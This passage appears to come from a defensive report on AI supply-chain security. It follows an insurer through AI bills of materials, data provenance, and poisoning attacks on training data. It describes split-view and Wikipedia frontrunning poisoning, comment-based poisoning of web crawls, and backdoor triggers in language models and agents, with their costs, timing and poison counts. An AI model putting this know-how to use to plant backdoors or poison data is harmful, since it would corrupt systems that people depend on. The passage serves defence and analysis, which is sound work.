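The 2026 baseline applies to AI software but has no AI-specific fields. CISA and its partners mention model cards and data cards, which developers publish to describe models and datasets, as examples of extra information that might be useful. They refer readers to the G7 elements for possible fields.

ANSSI, one of the agencies behind those elements, expects an AIBOM to shorten the response to vulnerabilities and security breaches. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 elements in seven clusters:

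| Cluster | Elements | What the author records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool; its format and signature; how the components relate |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, producer, version, date and components; how data moves through it; what happens to users' data; inputs and outputs; area of use |
| Models | 13 | Identity, hash, licence, lineage, architecture, training methods, known limitations |
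| Datasets | 10 | Identity, content, hash, provenance, statistics, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security contact file, links to vulnerability databases |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security benchmarks; operational figures such as uptime |

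An insurer that already keeps a good SBOM has fewer than 50 new kinds of information to add. Seventeen of the elements correspond to the 17 fields of the 2026 baseline. These are all ten elements in the metadata cluster and seven in the models cluster that record the usual component facts, such as name, version and hash, for a model. Several of the other 33 record the same basic facts for the whole system or for a dataset.

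Of the other six model elements, one is a timestamp and the rest are specific to AI. One describes the model's abilities, known limitations and lineage, meaning the models its developer derived it from. Another covers its architecture, size and hyperparameters, the settings the developer chose for training. A third covers the model's inputs and outputs, how much text it can process at once, and its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model works with. The last two cover the training methods and links to outside material such as a model card or research paper.

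Lineage is probably the most useful of these for security. If the fine-tuned descendants that Nguyen, Le and Babar traced had all come with an accurate record of their parents, an automatic search could have shown users that their models had a flagged ancestor. The G7 group puts lineage in the same element as the model's limitations and intended uses, which makes it harder to search than a separate field would.

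The hash element also leaves room for error, because the G7 group accepts a hash of the weights, the model file or other files that belong to the model. If the insurer hashes only a weights file and the chat template is in a separate file, an attacker can change the template and the hash will still match. The five malicious models that the Malspark researcher found carried the attack in altered templates. The insurer would do better to record a hash for every file it downloads.

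Among the dataset elements, provenance asks for the most. The author has to record the sources, the method of collection (a web crawl, say, or a commercial agreement), the cleaning and labelling steps, and the creator. For synthetic data, which a program generated, the method of generation belongs there too. The other elements cover:

- the dataset's name, identifier and licence
- its content and format, and whether it served for training, fine-tuning or evaluation
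- a hash of the dataset file
- statistics such as the mean and range, where these are relevant
- whether it contains personal, copyrighted, medical, financial or national security data
- the software that people used to create and maintain it, and any dataset from which they derived it

The list includes a version and date for models and systems but neither for datasets, which is odd given how often datasets change. A hash shows that two copies differ, but not which is newer. The Institute for Security and Technology's memo on AIBOMs, by Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson, includes a version or date among its basic dataset fields and suggests a time-stamped release identifier for data that changes often.

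### What the insurer can fill in

Suppose the insurer now tries to complete the main entries for its downloaded language model and its image dataset. The result might look like this:

| Fact | Language model | Image dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | The insurer knows, from the hub | The insurer knows, from the publisher's page |
| Producer | The insurer knows whom the hub page names | The insurer knows who published the list of addresses; nobody recorded who took many of the pictures |
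| Hash | The insurer can compute it | The insurer can compute it for the list and for the pictures it fetched; only the publisher could supply it for the pictures the publisher saw |
| Licence | The insurer knows | The insurer knows the licence for the list; nobody recorded one for many of the pictures |
| Size and structure | The insurer can read them from the files | The insurer can count and measure the pictures it fetched |
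| Training methods | Only the developer knows, beyond what the model card covers | Does not apply |
| Sources of the data | Only the developer knows | The insurer has the web addresses |
| Cleaning and labelling | Only the developer knows some steps; nobody recorded others | Only the publisher knows some steps; nobody recorded others |
| Sensitive content | Only the developer could check the training data | The insurer can check the pictures it fetched |

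The insurer can fill in most of the information that identifies a file, but little about what went into it. For the image dataset, it also has to decide what counts as the "dataset file" before it can enter a hash. A hash of the list of image addresses would stay the same if the owner of one address replaced the picture there, so the insurer needs hashes of the pictures too.

Friedman and Leiserson expect the information gaps to be worst for the most widely used models, where they matter most. Many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so buyers will often lack this information. Friedman and Leiserson still want a field for it, with an explicit entry when the information is missing. They hope that a visible gap, together with customer pressure, will make developers more open over time.

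An empty field in an SBOM can mean that the information is unknown or that someone has withheld it. The 2021 baseline did not distinguish between the two, and organisations complained about the ambiguity. CISA and its partners now ask SBOM authors to state which is the case, and to have a process for handling questions about security-related information they have removed. If an author withholds essential facts about a component, the recipient may treat the SBOM as incomplete.

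The right entry depends on who writes the list. The developer of the language model would list its training data as "withheld", but the insurer should list it as "unknown" because it never had the details. An auditor who reads only the insurer's list would not learn that the developer has the information. A short note beside the entry would solve this, and would also record whom to ask if the training data later comes under suspicion.

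The G7 elements are less precise about missing information. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to mark an unavailable model version or hash as unknown, but it gives no such instruction for datasets, where most of the gaps will be, and has no separate entry for withheld facts. It intends authors to use its elements together with the general ones, so they can apply the newer rule from the baseline in these cases.

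The two lists conflict elsewhere, for example on how many producers a component can have. The insurer's fine-tuned language model has two producers under the G7 definition, which covers companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning and allows several entries. The 2026 baseline allows only one producer per component, to help distinguish components with the same name. The insurer could comply with both by listing the original and fine-tuned models as separate components, each with its own producer, and recording that the fine-tuned model derives from the original.

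The baseline has also replaced the field for a component's supplier with one for its producer, because CISA and its partners found "supplier" ambiguous, particularly when a distributor was involved. For models, Friedman and Leiserson want to record both the organisation that created the model and the organisation or service from which the user got it. Their version suits model hubs better, because anyone can upload a copy of someone else's work there. For the fake Privacy Filter, the entries would have listed OpenAI as the claimed creator and an unrelated account as the supplier, a mismatch that a careful user might have noticed.

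The insurer has the best chance of a complete entry for its own 100,000 claim letters, because it knows where they came from and can record each step as its staff remove duplicates, black out names and add labels. If it does not record these steps at the time, the entry will have the same gap as those for other people's datasets.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

An SBOM is useful at scale only if programs can read it. The two widely used file formats are the Linux Foundation's SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), which is an ISO standard, and OWASP's CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma has adopted. CISA and its partners let the producer choose the format and want recipients to accept any that is widely used, machine-processable and compatible with others. They removed a third format, SWID tags, from the 2021 baseline because it is not widely used.

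Both groups of maintainers have begun to add ways to describe models and datasets, including their provenance, lineage and licences. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* has one section on tokenizers and prompt templates and another on how a model was made. The G7 group mentions tokenizers only as an example and does not mention prompt templates, so a CycloneDX file can record a security-relevant fact that the G7 elements omit.

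A format has a field for each fact but doesn't specify which facts an author must supply. Two AIBOMs could both be valid CycloneDX files yet share little more than a model's name. The G7 group left implementation details out of its document, so toolmakers have to match its elements to each format's fields themselves. Friedman and Leiserson see the missing agreement between general policy and file formats as the main obstacle to adoption. Without it, a supplier may have to present much the same data differently to every customer, and each customer needs its own way of reading it.

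### Evidence from practice

There is little evidence that organisations keep AIBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools to create them, that at least two open-source projects also provide such tools, and that more than one major contractor claims to keep AIBOMs internally. They give somewhat firmer figures for ordinary SBOMs. More than 24 commercial and open-source products signed up for a US government showcase in 2024, and a tracker run by the company Cybeats listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations in June 2026.

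These figures count tools and rules, but a firm could buy a tool and still produce a nearly empty AIBOM. Measuring completeness would require comparing a sample of AIBOMs with the models and datasets they describe. Neither the memo nor the G7 and 2026 baseline documents report such a test. The insurer therefore has little basis for estimating how complete a typical supplier's AIBOM will be, and should ask to see one before making AIBOMs a condition of purchase.

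Friedman and Leiserson also doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum, for several reasons. They point out that the G7 group calls its elements "not mandatory", whereas the US baseline of 2021 presented its elements as necessary. They call some elements open-ended and expect others to need considerable standardisation before different organisations can use them in the same way. They object that the G7 agencies did not build the list with industry, open-source developers and security researchers, as the US government had done for the SBOM.

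The objection about the word "mandatory" is the weakest, because the 2026 baseline creates no requirements either and buyers can still use it as a common minimum. The complaint about open-ended elements is much stronger. Hashing a file with a given algorithm always produces the same value, so a program can compare results. But two people describing the "security controls" of the same system could give very different answers, since the G7 group's examples run from encryption to "administrative measures". For several elements, the author can enter just a link to a web page, which a scanner can't evaluate.

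Friedman is not a neutral judge of this. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) calls him an SBOM pioneer, and the memo recommends repeating the open process that produced the original SBOM elements. But his and Leiserson's alternative can be judged on its merits. It has nine basic fields for a dataset and nine for a model, most of which the insurer could fill in today, so a supplier would have fewer excuses for leaving them blank.

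However, the shorter list omits the facts an investigator would want most after a poisoning attack: the original sources of the data, the datasets from which it derives, and the history of its cleaning and filtering. Friedman and Leiserson put these among five fields that need more work before anyone can standardise them. They do not deny the fields' importance, and they are probably right that an unclear field would attract useless answers. Still, a firm that adopted only the basic fields could use its inventory to find known bad files but would struggle to trace bad data.

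### What an inventory cannot do

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself says that an AIBOM is "not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain. It wants organisations to connect the list to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. This works for a library with a known flaw or a model already reported as malicious, but not for a backdoor that nobody has found, because no database has an entry for it.

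The list also doesn't prove that its contents are true, since a careless or dishonest author can sign a false one. To reduce this problem, *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials" that attaches statements about integrity to each component and carries them forward from the dataset through training to the model in use. If the insurer's image dataset were found to be tainted, a system like this could in principle flag the classifier trained on it. The proposal comes with software, but its value would depend on whether dataset publishers and model developers make such statements and whether buyers have reason to believe them.

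An AIBOM also describes a system as it was built, not what it is doing at a given moment. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. An agent may start up for one job, call outside tools with authority a user has delegated to it, and then disappear. An AIBOM made at release would not show which tools the agent used or what data it took in.

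The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including a system's level of autonomy or decision-making as a separate element. It recognised that this could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, and that it may matter more as agents become more common. The group decided against including it, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety requirements.

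This loss matters to the insurer. Two versions of its claims system could have the same models, data and libraries, but one drafts a recommendation for a clerk and the other pays claims by itself. The backdoor that recommends payment whenever a letter contains an odd phrase would give the clerk a strange draft in the first version and send out money in the second. The two versions' AIBOMs could be almost identical, though the data flow entry might show that the second connects to the payment software, if the author described the connection in enough detail. The G7 group allows extra elements, so the insurer can add one that records which decisions the system makes without human approval.

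## Tracing where data came from and checking it is unchanged

An inventory can record where a dataset came from, but the insurer still has to check that the pictures it downloads are the ones the publisher chose. The AI data security sheet has detailed advice on this, much of it based on a single paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues. Most earlier research on poisoning had not covered how an attacker would get bad examples into a very large dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two cheap ways to do it.

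### Buying the addresses on a list

Publishers of very large image datasets often distribute only web addresses with captions or labels, like the insurer's image list, because hosting the pictures would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Domain names are rented, and when someone stops paying for one, anyone can register it. The new holder can then serve any picture to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different pictures at the same address.

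The attacker can't change the labels but can replace the images. Suppose the insurer's list links to images labelled "severe damage" on an expired domain. The attacker buys the domain and serves photographs of lightly scratched cars, each with the same sticker in the window. With enough of these, the classifier may learn to rate any car with that sticker as badly damaged.

To measure how much of a dataset an attacker could buy, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten image datasets in 2022 to see which had expired and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million captioned images, that share is about 41,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1%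 of its images.

The team also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so nobody received altered data.

In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's pictures (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model on the altered dataset to match images with text. All 1,000 came from domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attempts to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

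The agencies write in the sheet that effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. This experiment directly supports the $1,000 figure, though only on one dataset. The $60 figure has weaker support. It is the price of controlling 0.01% of the pictures, which Carlini and colleagues consider enough because earlier attacks had worked at that rate. But those attacks assumed that the attacker could also write the captions, and the paper reports no model trained on $60 worth of poisoned pictures. Still, $60 would buy control of 41,000 pictures, far more than the 1,000 in the experiment, so the figure is plausible if enough of them have useful captions.

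The paper is also inconsistent about how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. Its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, while its table of datasets gives 0.01% to 0.61%. The difference matters little here, because even the lowest value reaches the team's 0.01% threshold.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already done this by looking for changed pictures on domains that had changed hands since each dataset was released. In CC3M, a 2018 list of 3.3 million captioned images, one domain matched, but its new owner was only showing adverts. They found none in LAION-400M. The sheet is right to call the attack viable, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it.

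### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning works against sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia doesn't allow AI developers to crawl its live pages, but it publishes complete snapshots. For the English edition, copying starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time would probably miss the snapshot. But an edit that is live when its page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later.

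The attacker therefore needs to know when the copying program will reach a given article. The whole job takes nearly a day, but the program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia's operator publishes the start time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore estimate:

time for this article ≈ start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

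If the last snapshot copied an article five hours after the snapshot began, the next one should too. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers judged that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copy. They found that about 32% of reversions in 18 months of edit history took longer than an hour.

They then calculated the share of edits that would survive if an attacker tried each article once. For each article, they worked out the earliest and latest times it could have been copied. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time, and assumed that volunteers had until the latest time to undo it. With the best timing, the snapshot would have included poisoned versions of 6.5% of articles.

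The sheet says "industry analysis demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. "Estimated" would be more accurate, because the researchers made no edits. Their estimate uses conservative assumptions about timing, but it ignores the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker would reach 6.5%. The figure also applies only to English Wikipedia. Among the other language editions they studied, it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than the English one.

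A realistic attacker would target a few dozen articles, not 6.5% of them, and could retry an edit after a volunteer removed it. Predictable timing therefore matters more to such an attacker than the percentage.

The agencies suggest that sites copy pages in random order, or hold back the snapshot until reviewers have had time to check recent edits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that copying pages in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a one-off malicious edit, because vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average and so has only about a one in ten chance of being live when the page is copied. Holding the snapshot for a day would let volunteers catch about 90% of bad edits, while holding it for five minutes would let them catch 50%.

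Neither measure proves anything about a particular article, because an attacker can choose pages that few people watch or make changes that look right to a human reader. In the paper's version of the delay, only trusted moderators can correct the held copy, since otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. The sheet mentions only "freezing edits" and omits this restriction. Wikipedia would have to carry out both measures. The agencies advise users to take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but they don't name anyone who does this.

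### Checking each picture against its hash

The agencies recommend the paper's main defence against split-view poisoning, in which the curator publishes a hash of every picture next to its address. The downloader's program hashes each picture as it arrives and discards any whose hash doesn't match. Curators should also fetch the pictures again from time to time, and remove or flag any that have changed.

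A matching hash proves only that the picture has not changed since the curator hashed it. If a curator collects addresses for a year and computes the hashes only at the end, from a fresh download, an attacker may already have replaced some of the pictures, and the replacements will pass every later check. Carlini and colleagues mention that nobody saved LAION-400M's original files, so the hashes its maintainers later added may have this weakness.

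Hashes also protect users only if the download software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, including the main versions of LAION-2B, which the agencies still named in 2025 as an example of a vulnerable dataset. The team also added a check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the download traffic they saw, but the check is optional and doesn't protect users who leave it off. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

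When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, probably almost all for harmless reasons, since websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures. If the insurer's image list is as old as CC3M and has changed in the same way, an insurer that followed the rule would discard 62% of the pictures it downloaded and train on a third of the original dataset. A newer list might not do much better. About five months after LAION-400M's release, some 175 million of its pictures had already changed at least slightly.

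The loss is probably also concentrated in certain sources, because a website that recompresses one picture is likely to recompress them all. If most of the photographs of flood damage came from one local newspaper that did this, the classifier might end up with hardly any.

One possible answer is a perceptual hash, which stays about the same when a picture changes only slightly. The COYO-700M dataset includes these hashes, but Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a real defence because an attacker can design a poisoned picture that keeps the original's hash.

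The insurer could instead use the test they used to look for past attacks. It would discard a picture that fails the hash check only if the domain has changed hands since the dataset came out. This would keep many pictures whose changes are harmless and still block attackers who buy a domain. It would miss a hacked website or an owner who turns malicious, so it protects less than the agencies' rule. That seems a reasonable trade for a classifier that sorts photographs for a human claims handler. If the classifier approves payments by itself, the agencies' rule is safer, even if the insurer has to find more pictures elsewhere.

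Whichever rule it follows, the insurer should keep the pictures it accepts and record its own hashes of them. It can then retrain from that copy instead of downloading the pictures again, which would give an attacker another chance to change them.

### Signatures, ledgers and content credentials

A hash shows that a file has changed, but not who changed it or why. The agencies therefore want the original dataset digitally signed, and anyone who later revises the data to sign the new version. At the insurer, one clerk might remove duplicate claim letters and sign the result, and another might add labels and sign again. If the labels turn out to be wrong, the insurer can see whose key was used to sign them. The signature doesn't show that the change was honest, and a thief with a clerk's key could sign a poisoned version.

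The agencies recommend digital signature methods that can withstand quantum computers. This makes sense for the defence contractors among the sheet's intended readers, but an insurer that doesn't yet sign its data would gain more from starting to sign it than from choosing a quantum-resistant method.

They also recommend a signed, append-only ledger, a record that people can add to but whose old entries nobody can alter unnoticed. A common way to build one is to put a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. If the insurer permanently crops or resizes a picture, it should store the result as a new entry and document the change. Before each training run, it should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the database. Keeping entries permanently can conflict with a duty to delete data, which is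 a confidentiality issue.

The agencies hope that such a ledger would prevent any single party from manipulating the data undetected. Linked hashes alone can't ensure this, because an administrator who holds both the only copy and the signing key can rewrite the whole chain. The insurer would also need to give a copy, or at least the latest hash, to someone outside the team, such as its auditor. Carlini and colleagues propose a similar public system, in which dataset maintainers would publish each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes in an open log so that nobody could secretly give one customer a different list from everyone else's.

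A ledger that begins when the data arrives can't record what happened to the data before then. Content credentials are meant to record that history for pictures and other media. They are cryptographically protected metadata attached to a file, and they can show who created it, with what tools, and how it was later edited. In principle, they would solve the insurer's problem with harmless changes, because a newspaper that resized a picture could record and sign the resizing.

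This works only if cameras, editing programs and websites create the credentials and don't strip them out, so it helps more with new pictures than with an old list. The insurer would also have to decide whose credentials to accept, because an attacker can sign a misleading photograph too. The agencies quote a warning that the metadata does not show whether content is "true".

### What the documents want on record

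The sheet and the eight-agency guidance differ on whether data provenance tracking is ready to use, although four agencies signed both. The sheet, from May 2025, recommends setting up a provenance ledger now. The later eight-agency guidance recommends hashes and signatures but describes lineage tracking and data provenance as still "in development".

The guidance and the sheet are compatible if they mean different histories. The insurer can already log its own changes with ordinary tools. Recording a dataset's full history since its creation is much harder, because every earlier holder would have had to keep a record. The guidance is more realistic about the public datasets that most firms use, and the sheet is right that firms shouldn't wait to start logging their own changes.

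ETSI's 2021 report, one of the sheet's sources on provenance, came out two years before Carlini and colleagues published their split-view and frontrunning poisoning attacks. The sheet's measures against those attacks come from the Carlini paper.

The Coalition for Secure AI asks for a manifest, a document that describes everything that went into a training run. It should include:

- each data source, with its exact version
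- the address, repository or data broker from which it came
- hashes of the contents
- the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and how they are distributed
- every cleaning or conversion step

The coalition wants the same record for validation and fine-tuning data, and a protected record of the mixture weights. In its example, a developer takes 80% of the training text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. If an intruder raised the forum share to 25%, every file would still match its hash and every signature would still verify, but the model would train on five times as much forum text, along with any poison in it. The ledger the sheet describes records changes to the data, so it wouldn't show this change to the mixture weights.

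| Measure | AI data security sheet | Eight-agency guidance | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | For every item, from the curator, with a check at download | For data in general | In the manifest |
| Signatures | On the original and every revision | For data in general | As one way to protect the manifest |
| History of changes | Append-only ledger | Lineage tracking "in development" | Log of every transformation |
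| Mixture weights | No advice | No advice in its section on data | Cryptographic record |
| Data from the open web | Not recommended for those who can't vet it | Quarantine and test first | Less weight than trusted sources |

A manifest is mainly useful when someone reports that a source was bad and the developer needs to know which models used it. It doesn't stop a poisoned page from entering the training data, although the coalition calls provenance one of the most effective defences against poisoning. The insurer fine-tunes on a single set of letters, so a short manifest would be enough, and the mixture weights would matter only if the insurer added other text.

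### One check for each kind of data

Most of this advice is about training data, but attackers have other targets. Sherman, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues for treating each data component of the supply chain separately. His seven components are training data, test data, models, model architectures, weights, APIs and software development kits. He worries that policymakers focus on whichever component is prominent at the time, such as training data around 2017 and weights more recently, and leave the rest poorly protected. Rules written for only one kind of data could also conflict between countries.

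The insurer's own checks support his argument, because each component has to be checked against something different. The insurer can compare the training pictures with the curator's hashes, and the downloaded weights with the developer's signature. It needs its own hashes for the test pictures, stored where the people and programs that handle the training data can't change them. The eight agencies point out that a comparison against test data is worthless if someone has tampered with that data too. The insurer reaches the hosted model through an API and receives only its answers, so it has no file to hash.

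Seven separate programmes would be too many for a small firm, though, and the components overlap. A downloaded model's weights and architecture description usually arrive in one set of files, which a single signature can cover. Sherman's list is more useful as a reminder of what to check than as a way to organise the work.

### Whether to use web-crawled data

Web crawls are harder to protect than image lists or Wikipedia. A crawler follows links and saves whatever it finds. Nobody selects the pages, so there is no trusted original to compare them with. The sheet recommends relying on agreement between many sites, and not using data that can't be properly vetted until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

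The advice on agreement between websites comes from Carlini and colleagues, who suggest, for example, trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites instead of one. But they raise this as a possibility and leave the details to future work, while the agencies write that users of web-crawled data "should rely on" it. Requiring agreement would also discard most of what makes a crawl useful, since a photograph of a particular dented car or a good explanation of a rare type of claim may appear on only one page. Agreement also shows only that many sites carry the same content, which they may have copied from one another.

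It also fails against an attacker who can post widely, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied exactly that. Their attacker uses automated tools to leave comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming anyone, they simulated this by replacing real comments in stored pages with their own text, and then ran the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare training data:

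- 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public web archive, had comments
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text of the page
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality

Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which is feasible with automated tools. Most of those pages would have no comments, so an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need between 6,000 and 7,000 on the same figures, if all of them let strangers post.

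An attacker who gets text into the training data does not necessarily change the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included comments favouring one company over its rival, and the models came to favour that company. After further training on clean instructions and conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The experiment can't show whether this trend continues in current commercial models, which are much larger.

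There is also evidence of deliberately faulty text in a real crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run to frustrate crawlers. One of these, Poison Fountain, generates faulty code and text for website owners to serve to AI crawlers. The researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found an error, such as a false fact or broken logic, in 68%. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from traps designed to waste a crawler's time with endless meaningless pages.

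Fourteen documents with assorted errors are very unlikely to plant a backdoor, which would need many documents that teach the same trigger. The count is a minimum, because the researchers could only check sites whose operators had made their use of the tools public. Still, the finding shows that people are now trying to feed bad data to crawlers and some of it ends up in the archive that developers use.

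This makes the agencies' caution reasonable, but their advice is hard to apply to language models. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three large open collections for training language models. Wikipedia, the example in the sheet's advice on frontrunning, makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. An organisation that refused all web-crawled text would have to give up these collections and any model trained on them. It often couldn't tell which commercial models to avoid, because many developers keep their training data secret.

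The sheet's advice is for people who use the datasets. For a firm that downloads a finished model instead, the agencies ask for the developer's assurance that the training data contained no known compromised material. The insurer could therefore follow the sheet and still use a model trained almost entirely on crawled text that it had no way to vet. The assurance covers only compromised material that someone has already found, and the agencies admit that filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor".

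The agencies' advice against training on web crawls applies to organisations without the resources for due diligence. Yet their reasons, that a crawl has no trusted curator and no original version, apply equally to well-funded developers, who can filter the data better but still have no original to compare it against. The distinction makes more sense if it depends on whether an organisation has an alternative to a crawl. The insurer can train its classifier on photographs from its own claims, or on a smaller dataset that someone has selected and distributes as files, so it has little reason to use a raw crawl. It has no comparable substitute for the crawled data used to train a language model, so it has to rely on the developer's filtering and its own tests of how the model behaves.

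## Screening data and models for poisoning

Hashes and provenance records don't show whether the insurer's own claim letters are safe to train on. The insurer knows where the letters came from, but claimants wrote them. Suppose a ring of fraudsters wrote 250 of the 100,000 letters. Each contains the same odd phrase and makes a small, genuine claim that the insurer paid. These letters are authentic and their labels are correct, but the fine-tuned model may learn to recommend payment whenever a letter contains the phrase. The agencies recommend several ways to find such letters before training or detect their effect afterwards.

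### Checking the data before training

The eight-agency guidance recommends keeping outside data on isolated machines and automatically scanning it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before moving it to internal systems. Isolation works well against files that carry malware, but a poisoned letter does nothing until a model trains on it. Quarantine therefore only gives the insurer time to run a test, and the agencies don't name one that finds poison. The advice also covers only outside data, and a firm could easily treat letters already in its archive as internal.

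Anomaly detection is the most obvious candidate for the test. A program turns each letter into a list of numbers, such as its length and how often it uses certain words, then measures how far each letter lies from the rest and flags the most distant ones. The agencies write in the AI data security sheet that this makes it possible to isolate and remove poisoned inputs. That is plausible for crude poison, such as letters full of random characters, but an ordinary two-page complaint with one odd phrase won't look very different from the other letters.

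The program will also flag genuine letters about unusual claims. If the insurer discards the strangest 1%, or 1,000 letters, at least 750 of them will be genuine, since only 250 letters are poisoned. Those genuine letters probably describe the rare cases that the model already has too few examples of.

Other detectors measure how easily a model learns each example. Models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so the poisoned examples tend to end up with a low loss. A search for strange letters would miss this difference. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean examples end up with an equally low loss, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups exactly. Its method instead deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model and uses it to pick out the poisoned examples.

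Both groups of agencies also recommend sanitisation, which includes filtering, sampling and normalisation. Filtering removes items that break a rule, such as a minimum length. Sampling means training the model on only part of the data, but a random half of the insurer's letters would still contain about 125 poisoned ones. Normalisation converts everything to a standard form, for instance by replacing unusual characters. It could destroy a trigger made of rare symbols, but not one made of ordinary words.

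Ordinary words can be effective backdoor triggers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in AI agents that run commands on a computer. Their largest model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 10.5% of test prompts when the trigger used rare characters, and for 92.7% when it used ordinary-looking file paths containing a company's name. The two triggers reached the model in different ways, so wording alone does not explain the gap. The researchers also varied the topic and style of the poisoned documents, so a filter for duplicates or fixed patterns would have little to match.

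NIST's SP 800-218A recommends that developers confirm the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data before using it. This includes analysing the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, tracking its provenance when known, and including adversarial samples in training and testing. The developer must choose the method of analysis, so this practice has the same difficulties as the agencies' advice.

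### Outnumbering the poison

If the insurer can't find the poisoned letters, it could try to dilute them with clean ones. In the AI data security sheet, the agencies recommend adding enough clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones, so that the model "forgets" them. A firm without more data can create slight variations of the examples it has. The agencies note that dilution works only during training, and only if there are few poisoned examples.

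The insurer's 100,000 letters include 250 poisoned ones, or 0.25%. Adding 900,000 clean letters would reduce that share to 0.025%, but the model would still train on all 250. The advice therefore depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, five months after the sheet came out. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double the usual amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion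 to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became when the trigger was present. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. One hundred documents were not enough at any size.

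The insurer is fine-tuning a model rather than training one from scratch, but Souly and colleagues found much the same for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. When they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

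For the Llama experiments, they fitted this curve, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *p* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

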